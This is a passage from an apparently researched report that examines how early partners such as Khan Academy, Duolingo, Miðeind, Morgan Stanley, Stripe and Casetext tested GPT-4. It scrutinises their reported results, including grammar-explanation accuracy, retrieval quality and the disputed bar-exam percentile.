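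A companion experiment in the same district, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, came closer to testing the tutor on its own. More than 6,000 middle-school students practised on another maths program, and the researchers randomly gave some of them AI support and others the program's ordinary help. The paper reports that students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a higher share of them correctly. Oreopoulos and Low, apparently referring to the same experiment, report that the gains on a short test a week later were positive but small and too imprecise to rely on. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial of the redesigned Khanmigo, in which both groups practise on Khan Academy and only one has the tutor.

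## What did Duolingo and Iceland's language project find about languages?

Duolingo and the Icelandic company Miðeind both relied on people who knew the language to read and mark GPT-4's answers. Khan Academy could give Khanmigo a calculator and a worked solution for each exercise, but language answers are harder to check this way because a sentence often has many correct translations.

### A conversation in a café

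In Roleplay, GPT-4 has to follow several instructions at once, which Edwin Bodge, a product manager at Duolingo, listed in Tech & Learning's *What is Duolingo Max?*. The conversation should suit its setting, a café in Barcelona. GPT-4 should use only simple words and grammar, because the learner is a beginner. To match Duolingo's style, it should also be "goofy and quirky", which is hard with a beginner's vocabulary. Afterwards the app suggests more natural ways to say what the learner said.

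Duolingo's earlier chats followed scripts for situations such as ordering food or buying a plane ticket. The company had worked with OpenAI since 2019 and already used GPT-3 to correct learners' writing. Bodge said GPT-3 was good enough for that, but a chatbot Duolingo tried to build with it could be inaccurate. Bill Peterson, the lead engineer, told OpenAI that GPT-3 had been "close to being ready", but not enough for the team to trust it with open conversation.

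Both men said GPT-4 was accurate enough to use with learners, but neither gave an error rate for GPT-4 or GPT-3. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3 and didn't mention GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was new in GPT-4. OpenAI had already said in its launch post that GPT-4 could handle "much more nuanced instructions" than GPT-3.5, so Roleplay is a new use of an ability OpenAI had reported.

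Duolingo used a separate model alongside GPT-4, which it had trained with OpenAI, to help keep conversations on topic. This model checked the learner's messages and prompted the learner to try again if one was off-topic or abusive. Erik Ofgang, who reviewed the app for Tech & Learning as a beginner in Spanish, liked the built-in tips that kept a chat going when it got too difficult, but thought the product would be most useful to more advanced learners. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that GPT-4 didn't always keep to a beginner's level.

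### Saying why an answer is wrong

For Explain My Answer, Duolingo sends GPT-4 the learner's answer, the correct answer and some information about what the learner was trying to do. GPT-4 has to find the difference between the two answers, work out which rule applies and explain it without much grammatical jargon.

In an invented example, a learner writes *el agua está frío* for "the water is cold", and the app expects *fría*. A good explanation would be that *agua* is feminine, even though it follows *el*, which is normally the masculine word for "the". If the app instead told the learner that *está* was the wrong verb, the learner would have a new mistake to unlearn.

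Klinton Bicknell, Duolingo's head of AI, told Innovation Leader in July 2023 that the first prototype took about a day to build. Staff told the model which language a learner was studying and asked it to explain the learner's mistake without complicated words. The prototype "worked mostly right 70 percent of the time", but sometimes GPT-4 gave a made-up reason for why an answer was wrong.

Peterson was more positive in OpenAI's customer story, saying that GPT-4 got the team "from zero-to-ninety-five percent very quickly". He may have meant progress towards a finished product rather than accuracy, and neither man said how he arrived at his number. Bicknell's number is more useful because he was describing a specific fault in a specific prototype, though it is still a rough recollection rather than a test result.

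To improve on the prototype, Duolingo had GPT-4 explain many answers, and people who knew the language marked the explanations as good or wrong. They checked the facts first, then looked for jargon and for a tone that might discourage the learner. Duolingo changed its prompts and also gave OpenAI training data to improve GPT-4 for this kind of work, so the gains may have come partly from better prompting and partly from teaching the model something new.

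Some users had the features by about early February 2023, more than a month before GPT-4's public release. At launch, Duolingo offered them only in Spanish and French. It didn't explain the choice in its launch announcement, but one reason may be that each new language needed its own readers to do the checking. GPT-4 was also expensive to run, and Duolingo Max cost $30 a month.

Duolingo published no measurements of how accurate the explanations were, before or after this work, and none showing that the features helped people learn. In July, Bicknell said the company was "not sharing any numbers". It had planned to judge GPT-4's explanations by how many follow-up questions learners asked before they returned to the lesson. That would reveal confusing explanations but could miss false ones, because a learner who believed an invented rule would also go straight back to the lesson.

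### An independent test of grammar explanations

*GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) provides the kind of figures that Duolingo didn't. The researchers took 30 German sentences written by learners, from beginners to advanced, and gave GPT-4 each sentence with its corrected version. They used a simple prompt with one worked example to ask it to explain every correction.

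GPT-4 covered only 60.2% of the real errors. About a third of the changes it described were wrong, so it would have told learners that correct words were mistakes. In one case, the learner misspelled *schreiben* ("write") and left out *und* ("and"). GPT-4 explained the spelling error correctly but wrongly said that the word *Sie* had moved.

The researchers got much better results by splitting the job into two steps. First, a language model listed each change separately, such as *ein* becoming *einen*. Then GPT-4 received the list and the two sentences and explained each change.

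| | Simple prompt | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors found, German | 60.2% | 92.3% |
| Explanations judged correct, German | – | 93.9% |
| Explanations judged correct, Chinese | – | 98.0% |

Language teachers judged the explanations. If both German rates held for the same sentences, about 87% of errors would get a correct explanation. This is a big improvement from better elicitation, without any change to GPT-4 itself. Khan Academy used a similar method when it had the model diagnose a mistake before replying to the student.

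Song and colleagues took their sentences from learners' essays and exams, so the sentences were probably harder than Duolingo's short exercises. We therefore can't use their results to judge how good Explain My Answer was, but they make it very believable that the prototype often invented reasons, as Bicknell said.

Even a perfect list of changes doesn't show why the learner made a mistake. Someone who writes *ein Termin* where German needs *einen Termin* ("an appointment") may have the gender wrong, the case wrong, or both. A teacher could ask the learner, but Song and colleagues had GPT-4 offer both reasons.

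More recent research also suggests that models do better with grammar when they get relevant information in an organised form. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes a test called LingGym, in which models choose the missing word in a sentence. The models did only slightly better than chance without grammatical cues, and all of them improved when given the cues.

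### Why Icelandic is a hard test

Duolingo began with two languages that have hundreds of millions of speakers and an enormous amount of text online. Icelandic has far less text for a model to learn from, and its grammar is complex. An adjective has to match its noun in gender, number and case, and three genders, two numbers and four cases make 24 combinations, although some share a form. Icelanders also tend to coin words instead of borrowing them, such as *tölva* ("number prophetess") for computer, so knowing English helps a model less.

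Icelandic text can also take more calculation to process than English. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, drawn from a list that the developer fixes before training. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs explains that these lists have favoured English, so a model has to break words in other languages into more pieces. The amount of calculation typically grows with the square of the number of tokens, so an Icelandic sentence that takes twice as many tokens as its English translation may need four times as much calculation.

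### What the volunteers improved

Miðeind had previously tried to teach GPT-3 Icelandic by fine-tuning it on 300,000 examples, but the results were disappointing. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, then its chief executive, told OpenAI that the ability to produce grammatical Icelandic "just wasn't there with GPT-3".

With GPT-4, Miðeind used the edited answers from its 40 volunteers instead. OpenAI wrote that this method produced results with just 100 examples. The method may not explain all of the 3,000-fold reduction in examples, because the two attempts used different models and GPT-4 was much better at Icelandic to begin with. OpenAI also didn't say what "results" meant or how many examples the volunteers produced in total. It could have measured the volunteers' contribution by asking GPT-4 the same questions before and after the training and having Icelanders mark the answers without knowing which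 was which.

OpenAI's main example of progress has the same weakness. When asked for Donald Duck's Icelandic name, GPT-3 made one up that meant "Donaldi the Fool", ChatGPT said the name was the same as in English, and GPT-4 correctly answered Andrés Önd. This shows that GPT-4 knew more than the older models, but not that the volunteers had taught it anything.

GPT-4 also used the language of a question as a clue to where the person lived. When asked in Icelandic how many members parliament had, it answered 63, the number in Iceland's Alþingi. When asked in English, it replied that the number depended on the country and listed several. Inferring location from language would usually help Icelanders, but the ministry later warned that it wouldn't always be appropriate, because very different cultures can share a language.

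After one round of training, GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes. When asked whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in their prams, it correctly said yes and added sensible advice about checking the weather. But it wrote *fersk hrein vindur* for "fresh clean wind", when the masculine noun *vindur* needs *ferskur hreinn*. It also left the accent out of the word for "calmer" and used the wrong form of a verb.

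### What the 76.5% left out

GPT-4's 76.5% in Icelandic came from translated multiple-choice questions, which don't test how well it writes. If the question about prams had been one of them, GPT-4 would presumably have picked "yes" and got full marks, no matter how badly it wrote about the wind. Duolingo had a similar problem, because a model can choose the right form of a Spanish adjective and still give a false reason for it.

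The volunteers found a limit that was missing from the technical report. OpenAI had warned that GPT-4 made mistakes in general, but its published language scores didn't show that the model wrote ungrammatical Icelandic. OpenAI admitted this problem in the customer story, which also mentioned "translationese" (stilted text that reads like a translation) and incorrect cultural knowledge.

The translated questions may have had errors. OpenAI printed a few samples in the technical report, and some still contain English. The Welsh version of a question about the sky has "glas-ish" for "blue-ish", and a Swahili question about machine learning keeps the word "infinity". Some of the nine-point gap between English and Icelandic could therefore be due to translation errors rather than GPT-4's ability.

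Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked another machine translation of the same benchmark into Icelandic. Less than 10% of the 28 questions they sampled were free of errors. The exact share is uncertain because the sample was small and the three people who marked the questions often disagreed. The result also doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's version. The researchers point out that a model may still understand a badly translated question and answer it correctly.

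OpenAI later switched to professional translators because this gave it more confidence in the translations. For o1, a model it released in 2024, it paid them to translate the benchmark into 14 languages, not including Icelandic.

### Better Icelandic after the launch

According to the ministry, the volunteers' work was originally meant to estimate how much effort it would take to get a model to understand and write a small language. It seems to have required far more than 100 examples. By September 2024, Iceland had made over four billion words of Icelandic text available to OpenAI.

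| Model | What changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Fine-tuning on 300,000 examples | Could not write grammatical Icelandic |
| GPT-4 at launch | Volunteers' edited answers | Better than earlier models, but with grammatical errors |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Training on high-quality Icelandic text | Further improvement |
| GPT-4o | A larger, more multilingual list of tokens | Better support for many languages |

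OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. On 14 November, Miðeind reported in a *Fréttir og greinar* headline that, with its help, GPT-4 was now much better at Icelandic. In *OpenAI Data Partnerships*, OpenAI also credited datasets from Miðeind and the Icelandic government. OpenAI changed the tokens in GPT-4o after Miðeind had reported problems with rare letters and inefficient token use. More corrected answers could not have fixed the token list, which stays the same once training starts.

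A wider study supports the switch to large amounts of text. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge* describes a 2025 test by Jumelet and colleagues, who gave 42 models pairs of sentences in 101 languages and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. Accuracy depended strongly on how common the language was in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The results also suggested that later training, which includes RLHF, might make a model's grammar worse. But this test, too, only measures whether a model can recognise good grammar, not whether it can write grammatically.

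The ministry says Miðeind's benchmarks guided OpenAI's developers and confirmed that the model's Icelandic improved with each update. By October 2025, Miðeind had a public leaderboard of 59 models and six tests. In one, models must put 300 adjective-noun pairs into every case, in both singular and plural, a skill GPT-4 lacked when it wrote about the wind. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not check that test. They checked a sample from another test, which people had translated and adapted for Iceland, and found no severe flaws.

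Miðeind's machine-translated school science test was less reliable, with only 55% of the sampled questions free of errors. The translation replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, so a question about the man who made milk safer to drink referred to "Louis Guðmundsson" instead of Louis Pasteur. The researchers wanted more tests that require models to write Icelandic, since most existing tests are multiple choice.

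Translation contests do test writing. Ingimundarson and colleagues quote results from the 2024 round of the annual WMT competition, in which people rated translations from English into Icelandic on a scale from 0 to 100. Human translators scored 93.1, the best machine system 84.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, 81.9. These systems are now two years old, and newer models may now match human translators.

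*Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) describes Erlendur, a translation system that puts a language model's work through several stages, with extra ones for Icelandic. Miðeind built it partly because current models still had trouble with grammar.

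## What did Morgan Stanley, Stripe and Casetext find in professional work?

Morgan Stanley, Stripe and Casetext gave GPT-4 office work that their staff already knew how to do, so, like Duolingo, they could have people check its answers. All three reported good results. Only Casetext, whose staff worked with two law professors to give GPT-4 the bar exam, published enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

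### Answering questions from a bank's library

Morgan Stanley's advisers kept their research in PDF files on internal websites. Jeff McMillan, the wealth management division's head of analytics, told Fortune that finding something in them could take more than half an hour. The bank wanted a chatbot that would answer only from its own library, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley partners with OpenAI on internal chatbot for its advisors* (2023).

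The library was far too big to fit in a prompt, since even the longest version of GPT-4 could take only about 50 pages. The usual solution is retrieval, in which search software picks out a few relevant passages for the model to read. Suppose that a client asks an adviser what the bank thinks of Japanese banks. (The example is invented, and Morgan Stanley's system may have differed in detail.)

1. The adviser types the question into the chatbot.
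2. Search software compares the question with passages from the library and picks the closest matches. It often does this by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a note about "lenders in Tokyo" can match too.
3. The software puts these passages in a prompt, along with the question and an instruction to use only the material supplied.
4. GPT-4 writes an answer, and the software adds links so that the adviser can check it.

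The answer can be wrong because of the search or the model. If the search returns last year's note on Japan, even a perfect model will give an out-of-date view. If it returns the right note, GPT-4 may still misread it or add something that isn't in it.

The bank seems to have used this method before it had GPT-4. A WordSpike summary, which is a weak source because it is machine-written, describes early trials in which staff fed documents directly to GPT-3. The trials covered many more queries than the bank's older virtual assistants, which relied on 10,000 prepared questions and answers and handled only 10–20% of employees' queries. But the system worked less well in everyday use than in demonstrations. It was inconsistent and sometimes hallucinated.

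### How the bank tested it

McMillan told Financial Advisor that the bank and OpenAI were "essentially" developing the tool together. The bank's legal and compliance staff took part from the first day, according to UX Magazine. A week after the launch, *Morgan Stanley Wealth Management to create bespoke OpenAI model* (Dew, 2023) reported that advisers' feedback on the answers would help refine the tool.

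By July 2023, the pilot had grown from 300 to 1,000 of the firm's about 16,000 advisers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Inside Morgan Stanley's Big AI Test for Advisors* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the assistant went live on 18 September, later than McMillan had hoped, with a library of about 100,000 documents.

OpenAI's customer story *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* describes how the bank checked the system with evals, which are repeatable tests with fixed inputs and a way of scoring the outputs. In the first evals, GPT-4 summarised the bank's documents, and advisers and prompt engineers graded the summaries for accuracy and coherence. The team changed its prompts in response to the grades. Later it added evals of translations for clients who spoke other languages.

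The bank also ran a daily regression test, putting a fixed set of sample questions to the system to catch answers that used to be right but no longer were. A new document can push a better one out of the search results, for instance. Prompt changes can also affect answers, and Khan Academy had found that changing one sentence of a prompt could alter everything the model did.

Some of the fixes changed the search. Kaitlin Elliott, who runs the bank's generative AI projects, recalled going through the questions and answers with OpenAI and asking, "What can we change about our retrieval methods?" OpenAI later used the bank's evals as the first lesson in *AI in the Enterprise*, its guide for business customers. But it gave none of the grades in the customer story, so it is impossible to tell how often the summaries were wrong at the start or how much the new prompts and searches helped.

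### Was it the model or the search?

David Wu, who leads Morgan Stanley's AI product work, told OpenAI that the system had gone from answering 7,000 questions to answering "any question from a corpus of 100,000 documents". These figures don't show a 14-fold improvement, because the first counts questions and the second counts documents. The 7,000 may be the questions the system could handle reliably, or a prepared list like the one behind the older assistants.

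The search matters so much because GPT-4 needs the right passage to give a properly sourced answer. Suppose the search finds that passage for 80% of questions, and GPT-4 answers correctly 95% of the time when it has it. Advisers then get a correct, properly sourced answer to 76% of their questions. A model that never made mistakes would raise this to only 80%, whereas improving the search to 95% would raise it to about 90% with the same model.

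The bank could have measured the two parts separately by giving GPT-4 the right passage by hand for a few hundred questions, then comparing the results with those of the full system. It may have done so, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention it.

In an outside test, the startup Patronus AI gave models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic different amounts of material from companies' financial filings and asked 150 questions about them. In December, Fortune (2023) called the results poor, with models failing to answer or giving false answers. The test shows that having documents to work from doesn't make a model reliable, but the finding can't be applied directly to Morgan Stanley, because questions about filings often involve calculation, while an adviser may only want to know the bank's published opinion.

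OpenAI reports that more than 98% of the bank's adviser teams now use the assistant, and that "access to documents" rose from 20% to 80%. It didn't say what the 20% and 80% are percentages of. They could be the share of the library that advisers can reach through the tool, or the share of searches that find the right document. The adoption figure is clearer, but it counts teams, so a team may be included even if only one member uses the assistant. It is also weak evidence of accuracy, although advisers can follow a link to check an answer, while blind users of Be My AI can't check a description against the photo.

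GPT-4's part of the job was to answer questions from text it was given, which was a new use of an ability OpenAI had already reported. OpenAI had published reading comprehension scores, and its red team had seen GPT-4 search scientific papers. Morgan Stanley's work on prompts and retrieval got more out of this ability. OpenAI had also warned about hallucinations, and further reports of them add little without a rate.

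### Stripe's search for uses

Stripe looked for a wider range of uses than Morgan Stanley, which had one main product in mind. One hundred employees took part, from teams including customer support, risk and documentation. Eugene Mann, who led product work on Stripe's applied machine learning team, told OpenAI that the company wanted to know where language models "work well today and where they still struggle".

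Stripe dropped about 35 of its 50 ideas after testing and vetting them. The failures might have revealed more about GPT-4's limits, but OpenAI wrote only about the successes. Stripe may also have rejected some ideas because they would cost too much or save too little time, and those rejections would not be evidence about the model.

One successful prototype answered developers' questions from Stripe's technical documentation. GPT-4 read the question, found the relevant section and summarised the solution. Mann said it worked "out of the box". Morgan Stanley spent months on its assistant, but its task may have been harder, because a bank's library can hold several years of changing opinions about the same shares, while a company's documentation usually gives one current answer.

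Another prototype looked for fraudsters on Discord, a chat service where Stripe runs a forum for developers. Some were trying to get information out of other members, and others wanted to regain Stripe's favour after it had removed them. GPT-4 flagged suspicious accounts based on the syntax of their posts, and Stripe's fraud team followed up. OpenAI wrote that the model could also help identify accounts working together.

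This is the closest Stripe came to reporting a new ability. OpenAI had said at launch that it used GPT-4 for content moderation, but recognising a polite fraudster is harder than judging whether a message breaks a rule. Stripe didn't publish how many of the flagged accounts were fraudulent or how many fraudsters the model missed, and it would have needed both numbers to show that GPT-4 could do this. It is therefore safest to classify this as a new use rather than a new ability.

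### Did GPT-4 beat Stripe's reviewers?

Stripe's best-known result came from having GPT-4 scan businesses' websites and write summaries. Stripe needs to know what each business does to give it the right support. Employees used to find out by looking through the sites themselves, which could take a lot of clicking. Mann gave the example of nightclubs, whose sites are often "sparse and mysterious". He said that when staff checked GPT-4's results by hand, they realised that "the humans were wrong and the model was right".

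At the top of the same page, OpenAI says GPT-4 outperformed human reviewers in "business classification tasks", but the text below describes summaries. The tasks differ because one summary can beat another just by including more detail, whereas a business either belongs in a category or doesn't.

Mann's recollection is the only evidence OpenAI published. OpenAI did not give the number of businesses, the error rates for GPT-4 and the reviewers, or the time the reviewers had spent on each site. It also didn't say whether the people checking the summaries knew which ones came from GPT-4.

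Mann's remark suggests that staff noticed the reviewers' mistakes where GPT-4 and the reviewers disagreed. If staff checked only those cases, the comparison could easily mislead. If the two agreed on 900 of 1,000 businesses, for example, GPT-4 might be right about 60 of the other 100 and the reviewers about 40. Staff would keep finding cases where the model had corrected a person, but its overall lead would be only two percentage points. Nobody would have checked the 900 shared answers for mistakes. A better test would have had someone else classify a random sample of businesses without seeing either answer.

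The claim is still believable, because reading hundreds of websites is tedious and people doing it quickly will miss things. OpenAI had also shown that GPT-4 could sort text into categories. According to the technical report, OpenAI gave GPT-4 written rules during safety training and had it label the model's replies, for example as a good refusal, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. Sorting businesses was a new use of this ability. If Stripe had measured a lead over human reviewers, that would have added to OpenAI's published results.

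### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

Pablo Arredondo, a co-founder of Casetext, and Shang Gao, a researcher there, worked with the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito to test GPT-4 on the bar exam, which most Americans must pass to practise law. The professors had recently tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the questions right with the best prompt and settings, compared with 25% for guessing. The professors thought a model might pass that part within 18 months, and GPT-4 passed it in less than three months.

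This time the team used the whole Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test that many states share. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, reported these scores:

| Part of the exam | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Six essay questions | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Two practical tasks | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

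The pass mark ranges from 260 to 273 depending on the state, so GPT-4 would have passed everywhere that uses the exam. It got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, while people averaged about 68%. It did best in contract law, with 88.1%, but did worse than the average student in constitutional law and torts (the law on wrongs such as negligence).

The practical tasks resemble the work of Morgan Stanley's assistant. Candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of legal materials for an imaginary state, and have to write a memo without using any outside law. The researchers expected GPT-4 to struggle because it was trained on so much real law, and were "somewhat surprised" that it mostly kept to the material supplied. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at this sort of restraint. The exam, with only two such tasks, showed it in long documents that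 called for legal reasoning.

The team also found that GPT-4 wrote more detailed essays when given one part of a question at a time. Khan Academy similarly got better results from the model by replacing one long prompt for marking essays with five short ones.

GPT-4's worst essay answers contained serious mistakes. It had trouble dividing the assets of an invalid trust, and it misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how far into the future someone can control property. Katz and colleagues pointed out that many law students would struggle with the same topics. They also warned that GPT-4 might invent sources, and recommended keeping a person involved in any legal use.

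### From Casetext to the technical report

OpenAI made the result one of its main claims for the model. The bar exam is the only exam OpenAI names in the technical report's abstract, where it puts GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers. In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks Arredondo, Katz, Bommarito and Gao for "conducting the simulated bar exam". It lists Gao under Casetext, Katz and Bommarito under CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and Arredondo under both.

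OpenAI reported the score as 298 instead of 297. In a footnote to their March 2023 draft, Katz and colleagues explained that 297 came from the average multiple-choice result and that the best combination of prompt and settings would give at least 298.

OpenAI also helped with the study by supplying a version of ChatGPT that could process the practical tasks, which were too long for the public version. It checked whether the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data and found that they weren't. Casetext had its own interest in a good score because it had started selling CoCounsel two weeks before the result came out. LawNext (2023) reported that the company had now confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4.

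GPT-4's ability to pass the bar exam had therefore been reported by launch day, although people outside OpenAI had done the testing. Of the early users' findings, this one can be traced most clearly into OpenAI's own account of the model.

### Was it really the 90th percentile?

The percentile has withstood scrutiny less well than the score. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where it got its figure. Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote to their draft, saying that a chart from a recent exam would put GPT-4 close to the 90th.

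Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to charts for the February exam in Illinois. Most people take the bar exam in July, and many of those who sit it in February have already failed once. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking it. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
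|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes from an Illinois chart. Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores for first-time candidates. He assumed a bell curve with an average of 287.6 and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On this estimate, 62% of first-time candidates scored lower than GPT-4, and 31% fell below 270, the most common pass mark. The other 69% passed, including 31% who scored lower than GPT-4, so GPT-4 outscored 45% of those who passed (31 divided by 69). Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his abstract, but in his table that percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

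The 15th percentile is the least certain figure in the table. To get it, Martínez assumed that everyone who passed had scored at least 135 on the written half. But a candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong multiple-choice score, and Martínez acknowledged that the assumption was implausible.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. They stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had thrown out some high essay marks and had compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have set later students back. Neither point answers the objection about February. Stricter marking might have made the score of 297 too low, but it doesn't make people retaking the exam a fair comparison group. Martínez's July chart, from 2018, also predates the pandemic.

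The 68th percentile is therefore the better figure for ordinary candidates. Later researchers have used the lower estimates, for example in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training smaller models on bar exam questions. GPT-4 is still a very large improvement on GPT-3.5, which is at about the 1st percentile in the same July chart.

### How reliable was the score?

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. None of the other partners' findings described here has been independently checked as closely.

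He had more doubts about the written half. Official graders use a detailed marking guide, are trained, and practise on 30 essays so that they mark consistently. Two of the study's authors marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates, whose marks weren't known. The authors also showed some of GPT-4's answers to other people, who gave them the same marks or higher. They called these samples "blinded" in the March draft but "selected" in the published version.

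Even a modest grading error would affect the ranking. Martínez calculated that if the written half deserved nine points fewer, it would drop from the 48th percentile of July candidates to the 31st. GPT-4 would still have passed, because its total was 24 points above the highest pass mark in any state. It would have failed only if the authors had graded it far too generously.

Martínez also measured how much the prompt affected GPT-4's score. Given only a request to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With a carefully formatted prompt and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. The difference is about 14 points on the exam's scale, which raises the multiple-choice result from the 70th percentile of July candidates to the 95th. Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy and Duolingo said that better prompts had helped them, but none of them published a comparison like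 this.

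## How did partners' findings reach OpenAI?

Casetext's bar exam score is easy to trace from the people who measured it to the abstract of OpenAI's technical report. Other partners mostly reported their findings to OpenAI privately, through chat messages, meetings and training examples. Sometimes there is a record of what a partner reported but not of what OpenAI did about it. In other cases, OpenAI announced an improvement without saying whose complaint led to it.

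### Khan Academy's direct line

At first only two people at Khan Academy, DiCerbo and Khan, could use GPT-4. DiCerbo told CRAFTED that OpenAI put them in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they could talk to the model under a strict non-disclosure agreement. She was at Phoenix airport when she got access. She and Khan marvelled at the answers over the phone, but she couldn't say aloud what they were looking at.

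OpenAI wanted help with testing and a good example to show the public. In *Brave New Words*, Khan (2024) recalls that the company needed to show that GPT-4 could reason. It wanted to test the model on college-level biology questions, and Khan Academy had thousands of them. OpenAI was interested in biology because Bill Gates had said he would be really impressed only by a model that could pass the AP biology exam.

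When Altman and Brockman demonstrated GPT-4 to Khan, it answered an AP biology question correctly. Khan had them ask it to explain its answer, say why the other options were wrong, and write a new question of the same standard. It did all three, then wrote ten more questions. OpenAI later published GPT-4's top mark in AP biology, but it is unclear whether Khan Academy's own questions played any part in the testing. The demonstration doesn't seem to have surprised OpenAI. When Khan said that GPT-4 changed everything, Altman replied that he and Brockman had been thinking much the same.

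OpenAI then agreed to admit about 30 more of Khan Academy's staff. After their hackathon, Khan Academy dropped its plans for the next six months and agreed to OpenAI's request to have something ready for the March launch. OpenAI paired the team with one of its product managers, and they began holding short daily meetings. In December, Khan and about eight colleagues did some red teaming at OpenAI's offices.

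With daily meetings, someone at OpenAI could hear about a problem within a day. But meetings leave little for outsiders to read, and DiCerbo did not say what the visitors found in December. *OpenAI Gears Up for Business* describes similar contact with other customers, to whom OpenAI's sales team offered engineers along with access to the model. An engineer helping a customer fix a failing product would learn about the failure without a written report.

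### The maths labels

The early maths errors are the clearest case of a partner's complaint changing GPT-4. Khan told Gizmodo that his team was trying to find ways around the errors when it mentioned the problem to OpenAI. OpenAI's developers then discovered that the maths in GPT-4's training data had bad labels. They fixed the problem, and Khan said the model was now much better at maths.

Gizmodo didn't explain what the labels were. They were probably ratings used in RLHF, since ordinary documents from the internet don't come with labels. If the model answers "What is 7 × 8?" once with 54 and once with 56, and a hurried rater prefers the 54 because its explanation reads better, further training will favour answers like that one. OpenAI could correct such ratings and repeat the RLHF without retraining the whole model, which would have been practical in the months before launch.

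Khan Academy noticed the model's problem with maths, and OpenAI, which had the training data, found the cause. The only evidence for this is an interview with Khan, who gave no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The improvement was also incomplete, since Khan Academy still warned its supporters about maths errors on launch day and had to give Khanmigo a calculator.

### Teaching the model

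Khan Academy also helped fine-tune GPT-4, according to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Education with Shawn Jansepar* (2023), a podcast interview with Khanmigo's head of engineering. The notes list a segment of less than three minutes on Khan Academy's contribution to fine-tuning and RLHF, but don't describe the contribution. Khan Academy may have supplied sample conversations, ratings of the model's replies, or both.

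Ratings from teachers could have substantially changed how GPT-4 tutors. For example, a student might say that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and the model might write two replies. One gives the right answer, 5/6, and the other asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. A rater who wants a helpful answer may choose the first, while a teacher may choose the second because it lets the student see that their answer is smaller than one of the numbers they added. OpenAI collects many such choices, trains a separate model to predict them, and then trains GPT-4 to write replies that this model scores highly.

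Training of this kind changes GPT-4 for every customer, including rival makers of tutoring software. It also makes it harder to say who deserves credit for the Socratic tutor in OpenAI's launch post. OpenAI's staff suggested the prompt, but if Khan Academy then supplied examples of good tutoring, the released version may have been better at tutoring than the one DiCerbo first tried.

To measure Khan Academy's contribution, OpenAI would have to train a version of GPT-4 without it and compare the two. The same is true of the training data Duolingo supplied. Miðeind's contribution is a little easier to recognise, because few other customers would have been sending OpenAI corrected Icelandic.

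### From the pilot to the system card

In the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI wrote that a key goal of the Be My Eyes pilot was to inform how it could release the model responsibly. The card includes blind testers' complaints about invented objects and hidden faces, as well as OpenAI's report of fewer errors and its plans to allow descriptions of people. It doesn't link particular complaints to particular changes. The card came out only when Be My Eyes opened the feature to far more people, so earlier testers had to rely on each other and on the company for warnings.

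OpenAI used a different method with the thousand or so other early users of image input, who were part of what it called a developer alpha. It gathered their feedback and searched samples of their requests for medical questions, attempts to identify people, and attempts to get past CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots). The samples included questions about diagnoses, treatments and taking medicines. OpenAI also paid particular attention to pictures of children and to requests to judge someone's health or mood from a photo.

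People don't usually report their own misuse of a product, but a request for GPT-4V to solve a CAPTCHA is in OpenAI's logs. Logs are less useful for finding false answers, because a menu item the model invented looks normal unless the analyst also checks the photo.

OpenAI wrote that the samples helped it refine its evals, models and safeguards. But in the later part of the card that it cited for details, it named other sources for the new training data. To teach GPT-4V to refuse requests for illicit advice, OpenAI took existing text prompts and replaced some of the words with pictures, such as a photo of a knife. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of such requests in OpenAI's tests. For training on ungrounded inferences, OpenAI used the red team's examples. OpenAI may have used the alpha samples to decide what to work on, but it didn't trace any particular safeguard to them.

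### Evals anyone could write

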